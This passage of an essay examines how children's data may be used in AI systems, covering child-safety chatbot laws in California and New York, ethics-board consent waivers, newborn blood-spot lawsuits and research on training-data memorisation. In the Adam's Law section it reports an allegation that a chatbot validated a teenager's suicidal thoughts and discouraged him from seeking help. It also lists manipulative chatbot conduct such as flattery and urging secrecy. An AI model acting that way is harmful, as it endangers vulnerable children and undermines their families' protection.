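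The best-known test of these arguments is the case of Charlie Gard, who lived from August 2016 to July 2017. He was born with a rare inherited disease that starves cells of energy, and within months he had severe brain damage and needed a ventilator. His parents raised more than £1.3 million to take him to New York for an experimental treatment. His doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London believed that it would not help and that they should withdraw the ventilator, and the High Court agreed. On appeal, the parents' lawyers argued for a threshold: a judge could overrule parents who had found a willing doctor only if their choice risked significant harm. The Court of Appeal refused to add this threshold and held that best interests was the "established yardstick". It also accepted that a threshold would bring more cases to court, as parents tried to show that inferior treatments would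 do no serious harm.

The judges also thought that prolonging his treatment would probably cause Charlie significant harm, so his parents would have lost under either test. That may be typical. Archard and colleagues quote a barrister who thinks the choice of test would rarely change a judgment, because doctors tend to go to court only when they feel strongly.

The two tests give different answers when a parent's choice does a child no good and little harm. Such choices are unusual in intensive care but common with data. If the risk to Ana is low, her mother's agreement to request (b) easily passes the harm threshold but fails a strict best interests test, because Ana gains nothing. The strict test would also stop her mother from letting a charity use Ana's picture on a poster, which seems too severe. The research rules avoid both results by setting a low limit on risk.

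Diekema's concern is the state's power over families, whereas a law limiting what a company may do with recordings restrains the company and does not bring any parent before a judge. It does take away an option that some parents might want, but that intrudes on them much less than overruling them about their child's treatment, so it needs less justification.

### Best interests as a duty on companies

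Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The word "a" leaves room for other considerations. The article names courts, legislatures, public authorities and welfare institutions, but not technology companies, so a government that wants to bind companies has to pass its own rules.

Britain did this through data protection law. In 2020 the Information Commissioner, the regulator for that law, issued the *Age Appropriate Design Code*, usually called the Children's Code, and companies have had to conform to it since September 2021. It covers apps, games and websites that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the company made them for adults. The first of its 15 standards requires companies to treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration when designing a service. Companies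 may still pursue profit, but they must give the child's interests that weight when the two conflict.

The other standards turn this into instructions engineers can follow. Privacy settings must be high by default, and location tracking and profiling must be off by default unless the company can show a compelling reason. Designers may not nudge children into giving up more data. In the weeks before the deadline, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening, changes that campaigners credited to the code. Children benefited without their parents having to change any settings.

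The code also covers something close to request (b). A company should not disclose a child's data without a compelling reason. The code gives protecting a child from harm as an example of such a reason, and selling the data on for commercial reuse as an example of one unlikely to qualify. If Ana lived in Leeds, the tutoring company would need to explain why its partner's general speech model was different, and could not rely on her mother's signature as the explanation. The code is not a statute, but the Commissioner and the courts must take it into account when they apply data protection law.

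### Adam's Law

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking their help. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes his case and several others involving teenagers and young adults. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026.

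The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Many other states' chatbot laws protect minors only once the company knows or has reason to know their age, which gives companies a reason not to find out.

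The enacted text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), divides the protections into those a parent can change and those nobody can. From July 2027, a child's chatbot will by default have no memory of earlier conversations, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. A parent with a linked account can adjust these settings. If no parent links an account, the defaults remain.

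No parent can switch off the other protections. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, praising her excessively or telling her to hide what she is doing. The law also deals with dangerous parents better than the CHATBOT Act does, at least as the Act's sponsor summarised it. If a child seems about to harm herself, the company may notify a linked parent, but not if doing so would put her at risk of serious harm. It may instead connect her directly to a crisis line.

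Companies must also do some of the work that a review board does in research. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children of physical, financial and severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions and discrimination, and then reduce the risks it finds. Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that, though companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

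### New York's law

New York gives parents less power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may offer only to users they have determined to be adults. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or alive, claim a personal relationship with her, flatter her, ask unprompted about her feelings or encourage secrecy. It also may not use personal matters she mentioned in an earlier session.

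The act has no exception for parental permission, and any contract term waiving liability is void. Parents who thought a chatbot with a good memory would help their lonely 16-year-old could turn on its memory in California but not in New York.

US courts have not settled how far the constitutional right to free speech protects chatbot output. In a case over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida, a judge rejected the chatbot company's free-speech defence and let the claim proceed, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule. Companies may well raise the same defence against these laws.

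### What the laws allow for training

Neither state's law lists training among its prohibitions, but the two laws have different effects. California's Adam's Law allows a company to use or share the personal information it gathers from a child through a chatbot only when necessary to provide or maintain something the child requested, to protect safety, security or the integrity of the service, or to meet legal obligations. Training a general model for other customers does not seem to fit any of these purposes, and the law makes no exception for parental consent, so it appears to ban such training almost entirely.

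This reading is uncertain, because a company could argue that it trains on conversations to "maintain" the chatbot. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, had asked the legislature to prohibit training on children's conversations, but the final text contains no such clause. Ana's tutor may also fall outside the law if it only listens to her read and corrects her.

New York's act mentions training only in its penalties. The attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it, and to impose civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The threat of losing a model could deter a large company more than a fine. But the act does not make training on a child's data unlawful in itself, so a company that follows the rules on features and obtains its data lawfully can train on it.

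The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further. As Senator Ed Markey introduced it, the bill would bar a company that runs a chatbot from training on the personal data of a user it knows to be under 18, or passing that data to anyone else for training. A company could not avoid the ban by ignoring obvious signs of age. The bill has no exception for parental permission or for a teenager's own consent. Companies could still use the data to find and fix risks of harm to users, for example to test whether a chatbot responds safely to a child in distress.

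This would close the gap that COPPA leaves when a company trains its own models. But it would apply only to companies that run chatbots, and it excludes most publicly available information. A developer could still scrape a family's public blog for a child's writing. The committee changed the bill's rules on memory before approving it in August, so its rules on training may have changed too. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

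### Objections

The oldest complaint about the best interests standard is that it is vague, and the harm threshold is vague too. In *Harm is all you need?*, Giles Birchley compares English cases about couples who had paid for fertility treatment at African clinics and came home with babies who were not genetically theirs. The couples apparently believed the babies were their own, and all were thought to have given exemplary care. One judge found that the child was at risk of harm, partly from growing up with the false belief that his birth was a miracle, and the court removed him permanently. In a very similar case, the couple reportedly kept the baby.

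Archard and colleagues add that harm is commonly defined as a setback to a person's interests, so the harm threshold relies on the idea of interests too. Unlike the best-interests standard, it also requires a line between serious and lesser harm.

This reply is good enough for judges, who hear evidence about one child at a time, but weaker for a company with millions of young users, whose lawyers will read any vague duty in its favor. Legislators can write precise rules instead, as California and New York did, but these fit some children badly. New York's limit on remembering personal matters might stop a tutor from recalling which sounds Ana struggles with, if a court counted those as health information. The act exempts tools that only provide research or technical assistance, though it is not clear that a reading tutor qualifies. The best arrangement is probably a short list of absolute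 prohibitions on conduct that is wrong with any child, such as sexual conversation, and a general duty for the rest.

A company that judges a child's best interests has a stake in the answer. Adam's Law lets the company write its own risk assessment and choose and pay the auditor. The law prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result, and the company and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The full report is not public, although the company must publish a summary and the attorney general can demand a copy for cause.

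Defenders can answer that asking parents does not remove the conflict, because the same company writes the consent screen. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and California lets children who suffer actual harm sue over breaches of the main safety duties. Legislators could also borrow the independent advocate from subpart D, since someone with no ties to the company could better speak for children when the company assesses a new product. Research institutions have a similar conflict of interest, so federal rules require the boards that review their studies to include at least one outside member.

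The strongest practical objection is that strict limits cut children off from useful tools. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes age checks for everyone, bans for minors and legal time limits. Ambrose prefers better parental controls and an optional signal, set once by parents on a child's device, that would tell apps and websites the user is underage. The Business Council of New York State warns in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the New York bill, that poorer students who use AI in place of private tutors would lose most.

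Adam's Law gives companies an incentive to exclude minors, because those that do escape nearly all of the new duties and only have to check ages and explain how they do so. Some companies will find that cheaper than building a safe product for children. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, barred under-18s in 2025 after several lawsuits. When Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, he feared it could lead companies to bar minors.

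Limits on features and limits on access should therefore be judged separately. A child who loses a chatbot that pretends to love her can still use one that helps with fractions, if companies keep offering it. Ana would lose even less from a limit on training, but children in general would lose something. Speech software tends to be less accurate for children than for adults, partly because developers have less children's speech to train it on, and a complete ban on training with children's data would help keep it that way. Litton's argument about children's medicines applies here, though Ramsey thought such a loss worth accepting. A low ceiling on risk is easier to defend than a complete ban, at least if someone other than the developer checks that the risk is low.

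### Limits on Ana's three requests

Request (a), to adapt the tutor to Ana, is within the limits because she is the one who benefits. The company still needs her parents' permission, but some conditions apply whatever they agree to. The company may keep only the recordings that the lessons need and may not use them for anything else. The tutor may encourage her, but it may not tell her that it misses her or that she should keep their talks secret.

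Request (b), to pass the recordings to the partner, should fail as it stands. The benefit goes to the partner and its customers, nobody independent has checked the risk, and consent from Ana and both her parents would not change either fact. Markey's original bill would prohibit the transfer outright if the tutor counted as a chatbot. A supporter of the research model would allow a narrower version if the partner showed that the risk was minimal and built something for children who struggle to read, and if Ana and a parent agreed.

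For request (c), the agent may help arrange the speech assessment if a parent approves, but within limits. It may tell the clinic which sounds she stumbles over, but it should not diagnose her. Adam's Law requires companies to prevent their chatbots from doing so unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. The agent should send only what the clinic needs for the assessment. It may not favour a clinic that pays the tutoring company for referrals, even if her parents ticked a box allowing it.

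## The case for authorisation without family consent

Review boards can approve a study that no family has agreed to, just as they can turn down one that a family has agreed to. Some people would give institutions a similar power over AI. They think an ethics board, a school, a regulator or a group of citizens may authorise certain uses for everyone, so that a hospital or company need not ask the parent or the child. Since nobody consents in the strict sense, the authority has to come from elsewhere, usually from a fair procedure and from the small risk to each child compared with the benefit to many.

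### What an ethics board may waive

The American conditions are in HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board may waive consent only if it finds and documents that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if it uses identifiable information or samples, researchers could not practicably do it with the identifying details removed;
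- the waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare;
- participants or their representatives will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Researchers sometimes ask people for broad consent, which covers storing their data and using it in a general range of future studies. If someone has refused, the board cannot later waive consent for those uses.

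The same findings let a board waive a parent's permission and, according to HHS, the assent of children who are capable of giving it. This waiver is for studies that could not go ahead if researchers had to ask for permission or assent. A separate exception covers studies of abused or neglected children, whose parents may be a danger to them.

Whether a study can get a waiver of consent depends largely on the word "practicably". The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tells its researchers that the research itself must be impracticable without the waiver, and that difficulty in getting consent is not enough. If they plan to telephone some of the patients with a questionnaire, they can ask for consent to the whole study in the same call. They also need a thorough justification for a waiver covering data they have not yet collected. A review of twenty years of asthma admissions might qualify,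 because many families will have moved and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

Emory University's *Waiver of Consent* adds that boards should consider whether the people concerned would generally object if they knew about the waiver. This is easier to answer than what one child would want, since researchers can survey a population. But Patrinos and colleagues report that parents are more restrictive about sharing their children's data than adults are about sharing their own, so a board that assumes nobody would mind may be wrong about parents.

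### Hospital records and models

A hospital that wants a model to detect pneumonia on children's chest X-rays already has images and reports from past patients. Staff copy the records, remove names, addresses, dates and other identifiers, and give the rest to engineers under an agreement that limits how they may use it. American research rules generally do not count the use of records that researchers cannot readily link to a person as research on a human subject, so the review board often has no consent requirement to waive.

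*The pediatric AI readiness framework* (Sezgin and Boch, 2026) describes institutional review, data-use agreements and privacy law as the usual controls on such reuse. It treats AI that families encounter during care differently, and recommends that staff tell families when AI is being used and what it is for.

The case for authorisation without family consent is strongest where children are worse off if their data is left out. Sezgin and Boch cite a review which found that only 19 per cent of cleared paediatric devices had used children's data in training, and note that children supply under 1 per cent of public medical imaging data. Asking every family for consent would shrink that supply further and skew it towards families with time to read forms and some trust in hospitals. A model trained on that data might then work worse for other children.

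*Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence* (Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues, 2023) sets out ACCEPT-AI, a framework covering age, communication, consent and assent, equity, protection of data and technological considerations. Under it, researchers should report participants' ages, say whether and why they mixed adults' and children's data, and record who gave consent and how. They should seek assent when a child is mature enough, tell families at enrolment whether the child's data can be removed later, and warn them if training will make removal impossible.

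Two of the framework's examples concern public image collections that contain children nobody has labelled as such. Researchers who find these children cannot ask their families for consent. Muralidharan and colleagues would let researchers use children's data only to meet a clear need of children. This is stricter than the waiver rules, which cap the risk but set no condition on who benefits. Muralidharan and colleagues had not yet put the framework through a formal expert consensus process, so it is a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

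### Recording first and asking afterwards

In an emergency, staff have no time to ask the family for consent. Some hospitals now use cameras and microphones to record teams resuscitating children, and AI systems use the recordings to document treatment or assess the team. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no interviews of its own, summarises findings from earlier studies of parents and staff.

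Some parents found live video reassuring, but the same research identified risks of anxiety, renewed trauma and a sense of lost control. Staff generally accepted recording if the hospital kept the data secure and protected them emotionally. They also worried that managers would have plenty of time to judge decisions that staff had made in seconds. In one survey, about half of physicians opposed recording clinical encounters, citing fear of lawsuits. Researchers have barely examined how children feel about such footage once they grow up.

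De Masi and colleagues would let recording begin on the hospital's authority. Within 48 hours the family would receive a digital form explaining each proposed use, such as reviewing the emergency, training staff or developing an algorithm. They could allow or refuse each use separately, and the most restrictive option would apply until they answered. No hospital in the paper has tested this, and 48 hours after a resuscitation some parents will be with their child in intensive care or planning a funeral. The restrictive default protects those parents because the hospital gains no further use of the recording if they don't reply. The proposal also limits the hospital's authority to making the recording, which cannot be delayed as training an algorithm can.

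### The blood spots

American states have stored blood from millions of newborn babies, and parents in several states sued over what happened to the samples after testing. The blood comes from a heel prick within a day or two of birth, and a few drops are collected on a paper card. A laboratory tests them for rare disorders that can kill or disable a child before symptoms appear. Few people object when a state screens without asking parents, because the test benefits the baby, the risk is trivial and delay can be fatal.

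Texas used to throw its newborn blood-spot cards away after a short time. In 2002 the health department began keeping them indefinitely, and they accumulated at 800,000 a year. The Texas Tribune's *DNA Deception* (2010) found that officials never told parents. Researchers used the spots to study club foot, childhood cancer and exposure to lead before birth. Between 2003 and 2007 the department also gave 800 samples, with identifying details removed, to an Armed Forces laboratory that was building a DNA database to help identify missing persons and solve old crimes.

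Internal emails show that staff saw the problem. One official wrote that parents "never consented for blood spots to be used for research". When the university that stored the cards wanted to issue a press release, another official warned that it would probably only bring bad publicity, and the university dropped the idea. The department later said that its intentions were good and that nobody could trace the samples to a particular child.

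Five parents sued in 2009. The department settled that December, before it had to hand over documents, and agreed to destroy more than five million spots. The Texas Tribune's *DNA Destruction* (2010) reports that privacy advocates made a late attempt to save the spots by proposing a research database that would contact the families and ask for their consent electronically. The plaintiffs were willing to give up the settlement for it, but the department did not agree. After the newspaper revealed the transfer to the military laboratory, the plaintiffs withdrew their offer, and the spots were sent to an incinerator near Houston.

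By 2009 Texas had a law that let parents opt out of the storage of their newborns' blood spots. The Scientist's *Consent issues nix blood samples* (2009) reported about 6,900 signed opt-out forms from nearly 250,000 babies in the first five months, or under 3 per cent. Supporters of institutional authorisation can fairly say that most parents go along with research when officials are open about it. But parents of a newborn are unlikely to read a leaflet, so a low rate of refusal is weak evidence of agreement. For babies born since 2012, Texas destroys the spots after two years unless the parents agree to longer storage.

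Michigan's legal fight lasted longer. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Kanuszewski, et al. v. Mich. Dep't of Health & Hum. Servs*, the state does not ask parents before it takes, tests or stores newborns' blood. Since May 2010 it has asked them about research, but not about storage or other uses. The district court found that the state had been required since 1987 to ask about transfers to outsiders, so it had neglected this duty for more than two decades. Researchers pay to use the blood spots, and the police can occasionally obtain them. The state may keep a blood-spot card for up to a hundred years even when the parents have not agreed to research, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rules Michigan's newborn blood screening program constitutional*.

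Four families with nine children sued in February 2018. The trial judge dismissed the case that August, an appeals court revived part of it in 2019, and in 2022 the state agreed to destroy more than three million blood spots. The judge then found that the programme violated the rights of the children and their parents. The appeals court reversed that ruling 3–0 on 25 June 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Consider Michigan Newborn Blood Screening Case* (2026) reports that on 23 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The state still holds millions of spots.

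Part of the appeal depended on parents' right to direct their children's medical care. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the judges' finding that the later uses do not "constitute medical care for the child who provided the blood spots". This finding helped the state in court, but it also removes the best moral argument for not asking parents. Michigan may test a baby without permission because the test might save her. Keeping her blood spots in a freezer for a century does not benefit her, so it needs a separate justification. The constitution may not require the state to ask for consent, but that does not show that the state was right to proceed without it.

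Secrecy also deprived researchers of many samples. MPR News' *After settlement, Minn. to destroy 1.1M newborn blood samples* (2014) describes a similar case in Minnesota, where 21 families sued. Together the three states destroyed or agreed to destroy more than nine million cards or spots, many of which parents would probably have let researchers keep.

### When a school agrees for the parents

A teacher who wants thirty pupils to use a reading program cannot easily run the lesson if four parents have not replied to a consent request. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance on COPPA therefore lets a school consent in the parents' place, but only if the company collects the children's information for the school's use and benefit and for no other commercial purpose. That guidance still applies because the agency left new provisions on educational technology out of its 2025 amendments. According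 to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it did so because they might conflict with changes it expected the Department of Education to make to student privacy rules.

The Edmodo case shows how a company can abuse the arrangement. In 2023 the US government alleged that Edmodo, an online classroom platform, had used children's data for advertising without valid permission and had tried to pass its legal duties on to schools. The settlement imposed a $6 million penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay. It also barred Edmodo from requiring pupils to give more information than a lesson needs and from treating schools as responsible for its compliance. Edmodo had to delete any models or algorithms it had built with data collected without authorisation from a parent or school.

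In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning*, parents sued IXL, which sells online exercises to schools, over its use of their children's data. IXL argued that the schools had accepted its terms as the parents' agents, so a clause in those terms required the parents to take the dispute to private arbitration instead of court. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected this argument, and the Federal Trade Commission filed a brief supporting the parents when IXL appealed. A school's authority to approve an online exercise does not let it waive a family's right to sue.

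Schools have a better claim to authorise than companies do, since they answer to elected boards or governments and know the children. But a school is often a customer that got the software cheaply, and teachers who choose an app in their spare time are not carrying out an ethics review. A pupil also cannot easily refuse what her whole class is doing.

### Legitimate interests in Europe

In Europe, a company can use personal data without consent if it relies on legitimate interests, a GDPR ground that calls for particular care with children. People can object afterwards, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

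In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, published an opinion on AI models at the request of the Irish regulator. The Board accepted that companies may sometimes rely on legitimate interests to train a model. A company must name a real and lawful interest and show that it could not achieve the same thing with less personal data or less intrusion. It must also weigh that interest against the effects on people, including whether they could reasonably have expected the use. Safeguards such as an easy way to object can shift this assessment in the company's favour. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase the data or even the model.

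The opinion sets no separate rule for children's data, so each company makes its own assessment first, and a regulator may check it later. Meta relied on legitimate interests when it began training on European users' public posts in May 2025. It left out minors' accounts, but an adult's public post may still show a child. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests for AI training, while keeping the special regard for children.

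Legitimate interests is the weakest form of authorisation without consent, because the party that wants the data decides whether its interests outweigh the child's. Defenders point out that regulators can fine a company that gets this wrong, and that a parent isn't an independent judge either. But a parent at least has no stake in saying yes. A company has less excuse for relying on this ground when the child is its own user and it has her parents' email address, because it can easily ask them.

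### Asking the public

A small group of citizens could also decide for everyone. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland held on abortion and same-sex marriage.

A regulator or company would submit a written request describing how it wants to use people's data. Organisers would invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw between 30 and 200 members by lottery from those who accepted, so that the group resembled the population. Members would hear from and question the company and independent experts, then discuss the request in small groups with a neutral facilitator. They could accept it, accept it on conditions or reject it, and their recommendation would go forward only with at least 75 per cent support. A new assembly would meet if the technology or the law changed.

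In one of the paper's two examples, which is close to request (b), a start-up offers to pay several online platforms for pictures that users uploaded years earlier. Many users have closed their accounts, and other people appear in the pictures, so the platforms cannot ask everyone. The assembly refuses because nobody who agreed to the old terms could have foreseen image-generating models. The example illustrates how the procedure would work, but Kyi and colleagues invented the outcome and have not held an assembly, so it is not evidence of what real citizens would decide.

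Kyi and colleagues mention children only in passing, as a group whose concerns may differ. An assembly of adults deciding about children's recordings would work more like a parliament than a way of obtaining consent. Including children would partly remedy this. In 2022 Ireland held an assembly on biodiversity loss whose 35 members were aged 7 to 17. Children of that age could say what they find creepy or unfair about an AI tutor, even if few of them understand how it is trained.

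The strongest objection is that the assembly's members would be giving away something that belongs to others. Even if 80 per cent of them accept a use, a family that strongly opposes it has not consented in any ordinary sense. Supporters would do better to describe the assembly as a way of making public rules, and to let families opt out of whatever it permits.

### What could make it legitimate

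Governments already use personal information without consent when the purpose depends on near-complete records. For example, doctors report infectious diseases to public health officials because asking permission first would delay the response to an outbreak. Children also benefit from the records of earlier patients who were never asked for consent. Someone who accepts these practices cannot hold that every use of a child's data requires a family's agreement.

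Critics reply that institutions usually authorise what they want to do anyway. The Texas health department collected and stored the samples, and also judged its own research policy. A hospital's board is drawn largely from the hospital itself, and its members may hope that the new model succeeds. Institutions are also poor at noticing when an excuse no longer holds. Contacting five million families was a serious obstacle in 2002, but a company with an app can now put a question to every parent within a day.

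The Texas officials acted illegitimately because they decided in private and avoided telling the people concerned, even though a sample with no name attached was unlikely to physically harm any baby. An institution has a much better claim to use data without family consent if it announces the use beforehand, lets someone without a stake in the result judge the risk, and makes it easy to opt out. It should also use the data for something that children need, as ACCEPT-AI recommends, and not treat approval for one purpose as approval for another.

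Even a use that met all these conditions would override some parents who never saw the announcement and would have said no. That drawback is easier to accept when requiring consent would make the research impossible than when it would only lower the response rate.

### Who could authorise Ana's requests

If Ana's school chose the tutor, the school may authorise request (a), to adapt the tutor to her, as long as the company uses the recordings only for her lessons. The school should tell her parents and offer her another way to practise if they object. If her parents signed her up at home, no institution needs to consent for them. COPPA's exception for voice recordings doesn't apply, because the tutor keeps Ana's. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the exception lets a company skip a parent's permission when it collects only a child's voice to answer a specific request and deletes the file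 immediately.

Request (b), to pass the recordings to the partner, fails as it stands. A school could not authorise it, because training the partner's product is a separate commercial purpose. An ethics board applying the federal test should refuse a waiver, because the company can ask her parents. In Europe, recordings that reveal a speech disorder may count as health data, which the company cannot use on the basis of legitimate interests alone.

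Suppose a university ran a public version of the project, collecting children's speech from many schools to help software understand children who struggle to read. An independent board would check the risk, the university would publish its plans and notify families, and any child or parent could opt out before the recordings left the school. A supporter of institutional authorisation could accept that without a signature from Ana's mother, although someone who believes in parental permission would still want one.

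No outside authorisation should replace the family's for request (c), to let an agent book a speech assessment. A board or assembly can judge a policy for a hundred thousand children, but it cannot know whether Ana has already seen a therapist or is afraid of going. A school may check every pupil's speech to plan its teaching, but American special education law requires it to get a parent's consent before it first evaluates a child for a disability. A commercial agent has a weaker claim than a school to go ahead without that consent.

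## What training on a child's data does to the child

Several arguments about request (b), to pass Ana's recordings to the partner, depend on facts about training. An ethics board can waive a parent's permission only if the risk to Ana is minimal. A parent who agrees because she can change her mind later is assuming that the partner could remove Ana's recordings from a finished model. Researchers have tested both the risk and the possibility of removal, mostly on text and pictures from adults, and the answers depend heavily on the kind of model and the kind of record.

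### How a model comes to memorise a record

The partner would mix Ana's recordings with millions of others. The model would learn most of the same things from other children, such as how a nine-year-old tends to say "th", so it would behave almost identically without her recordings.

Models sometimes memorise particular records, which means they give those records a much higher probability than general patterns could explain. Extraction means getting a model to output a memorised record. Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation, because each time a model trains on the same text, its parameters shift towards reproducing it. Unusual content can also raise the risk. Nothing in the other examples helps a model to predict a child's telephone number, so it can reduce its error only by storing the digits. But unusual records are not always memorised first. *Diffusion Models Preferentially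 Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on 10,000 celebrity portraits reproduced faces with common features earlier in its training than unusual ones.

### What extraction tests find

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the best measurements of memorization come from models whose training data is public. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested one such language model, OLMo 2. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries that appeared too late to be included. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage (a token is a word or part of one) and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

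The model reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54 per cent of the training passages. Comparison with unseen passages showed that predictable prose alone would produce a rate of about 1.84 per cent, which accounts for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. The model reproduced 50 tokens for 0.74 per cent of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones.

Individual documents differ widely from that average. Cooper and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on whole books, comparing each with a newer book by the same author. They found that the largest version they tested had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and practically none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. Someone making 100,000 attempts at each passage could extract only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, so the rest of the memorised text was out of practical reach.

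The number of times a passage occurs in the training data explains much of the variation in how often models reproduce it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave three open models the openings of random training documents and searched the models' entire training data for the text they produced. One model, Comma, continued passages correctly 0.9 per cent of the time when they occurred once in its data and 48.5 per cent of the time when they occurred at least ten times, though only 26 passages were in the second group. When prompted with everyday sentences, the models produced long copied passages in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs.

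Without a prompt, the models copied much more, mostly computer code, licences and other boilerplate. That is reassuring for a child whose school story is on one web page, but less so for a child whose name is in a news report that hundreds of sites republished. Even a single appearance carries some risk, since 6.6 per cent of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurs only once in its training data.

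Speech recognisers, the models closest to request (b), can leak training data too. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models* (2022), Ehsan Amid, Om Thakkar, Arun Narayanan and colleagues at Google covered the spoken names in a model's training recordings with noise and had the model transcribe them. The model filled in the right name 11.8 per cent of the time. An attacker would need the rest of the recording, and a change to the training method greatly reduced the leak. Ana mostly reads the tutor's own texts aloud, which reveal nothing about her, but she may also chat to it about her brother.

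The most worrying results come from medical image generators, which hospitals and researchers build to produce artificial scans. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) recounts a study in which one generator leaked 59 per cent of a small set of blood-vessel scans and another 33 per cent of a larger set of knee scans. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) describes a later, broader evaluation in which researchers classed over 37 per cent of patient records as memorised and nearly 70 per cent of generated samples as copies of a patient's data.

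Removing names from scans does not stop a generative model from reproducing them. Larger training sets reduce such copying, as *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) notes, but there may never be enough scans of a rare childhood disease to build a large set. A hospital's pneumonia detector carries much less of this risk because it outputs a diagnosis, not an image.

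General image generators learn from far more pictures, and most people in those pictures are fairly safe from being reproduced by name. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan et al., 2026) tested four generators on the names of 1,269 public figures and on similar invented names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. The generators often drew the famous people recognisably, but for the least famous tenth, the test could hardly distinguish the real names from the invented ones. A child whose picture is on a family blog is much more like the least famous group than the famous one.

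### LAION-5B

The best-known case of children's data in AI training concerns LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION compiled it, and the makers of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, trained them on parts of it. Anyone who wants to use the list has to run a program that downloads the images, because it contains only the links and captions.

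Human Rights Watch (2024) announced in June that it had found 170 photos of Brazilian children through the list, and in July its *Australia* (2024) added 190 of Australian children. One of the Australian photos shows two boys aged three and four in front of a mural, and the caption gives their full names and the name of their preschool in Perth. Many of the photos came from family blogs or school websites that few people had looked at. One came from a YouTube video that its owner had kept out of search results.

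By September the count had reached 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024). The organisation had reviewed fewer than 0.0001 per cent of the entries, or under 6,000, so the list almost certainly includes many more children. Nobody can calculate how many from this review, because Human Rights Watch did not present the entries it reviewed as a random sample.

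A later audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a newer list of 12.8 billion images that overlaps heavily with LAION-5B. It found children's passports and birth certificates, and a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The sample also included 315 items from websites that had joined certified programmes for complying with COPPA, and 14 of those showed a child's face. CommonPool's curators blur faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces.

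LAION had already withdrawn its list in December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to images of child sexual abuse in it. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, that matched lists of suspected abuse images. Human Rights Watch also supplied 399 links, and LAION removed those that matched its list, although it could confirm private information about children in only some of them. The gap between Human Rights Watch's figure of 720 and LAION's 399 may be partly because the first counts children and the second counts links. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photos it had identified were gone.

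LAION cleaned only its own list of links. Companies with older copies of the list had to clean those themselves, and the pictures stayed on the web unless somebody took them down, which LAION said was the job of children and their guardians. Taking a picture down does help somewhat, since anyone who uses the list later can fetch only what is still online. When Hong and colleagues tried their CommonPool links in April 2025, about a fifth failed. But parents can't remove photos they don't know are on the list, and other sites may hold copies.

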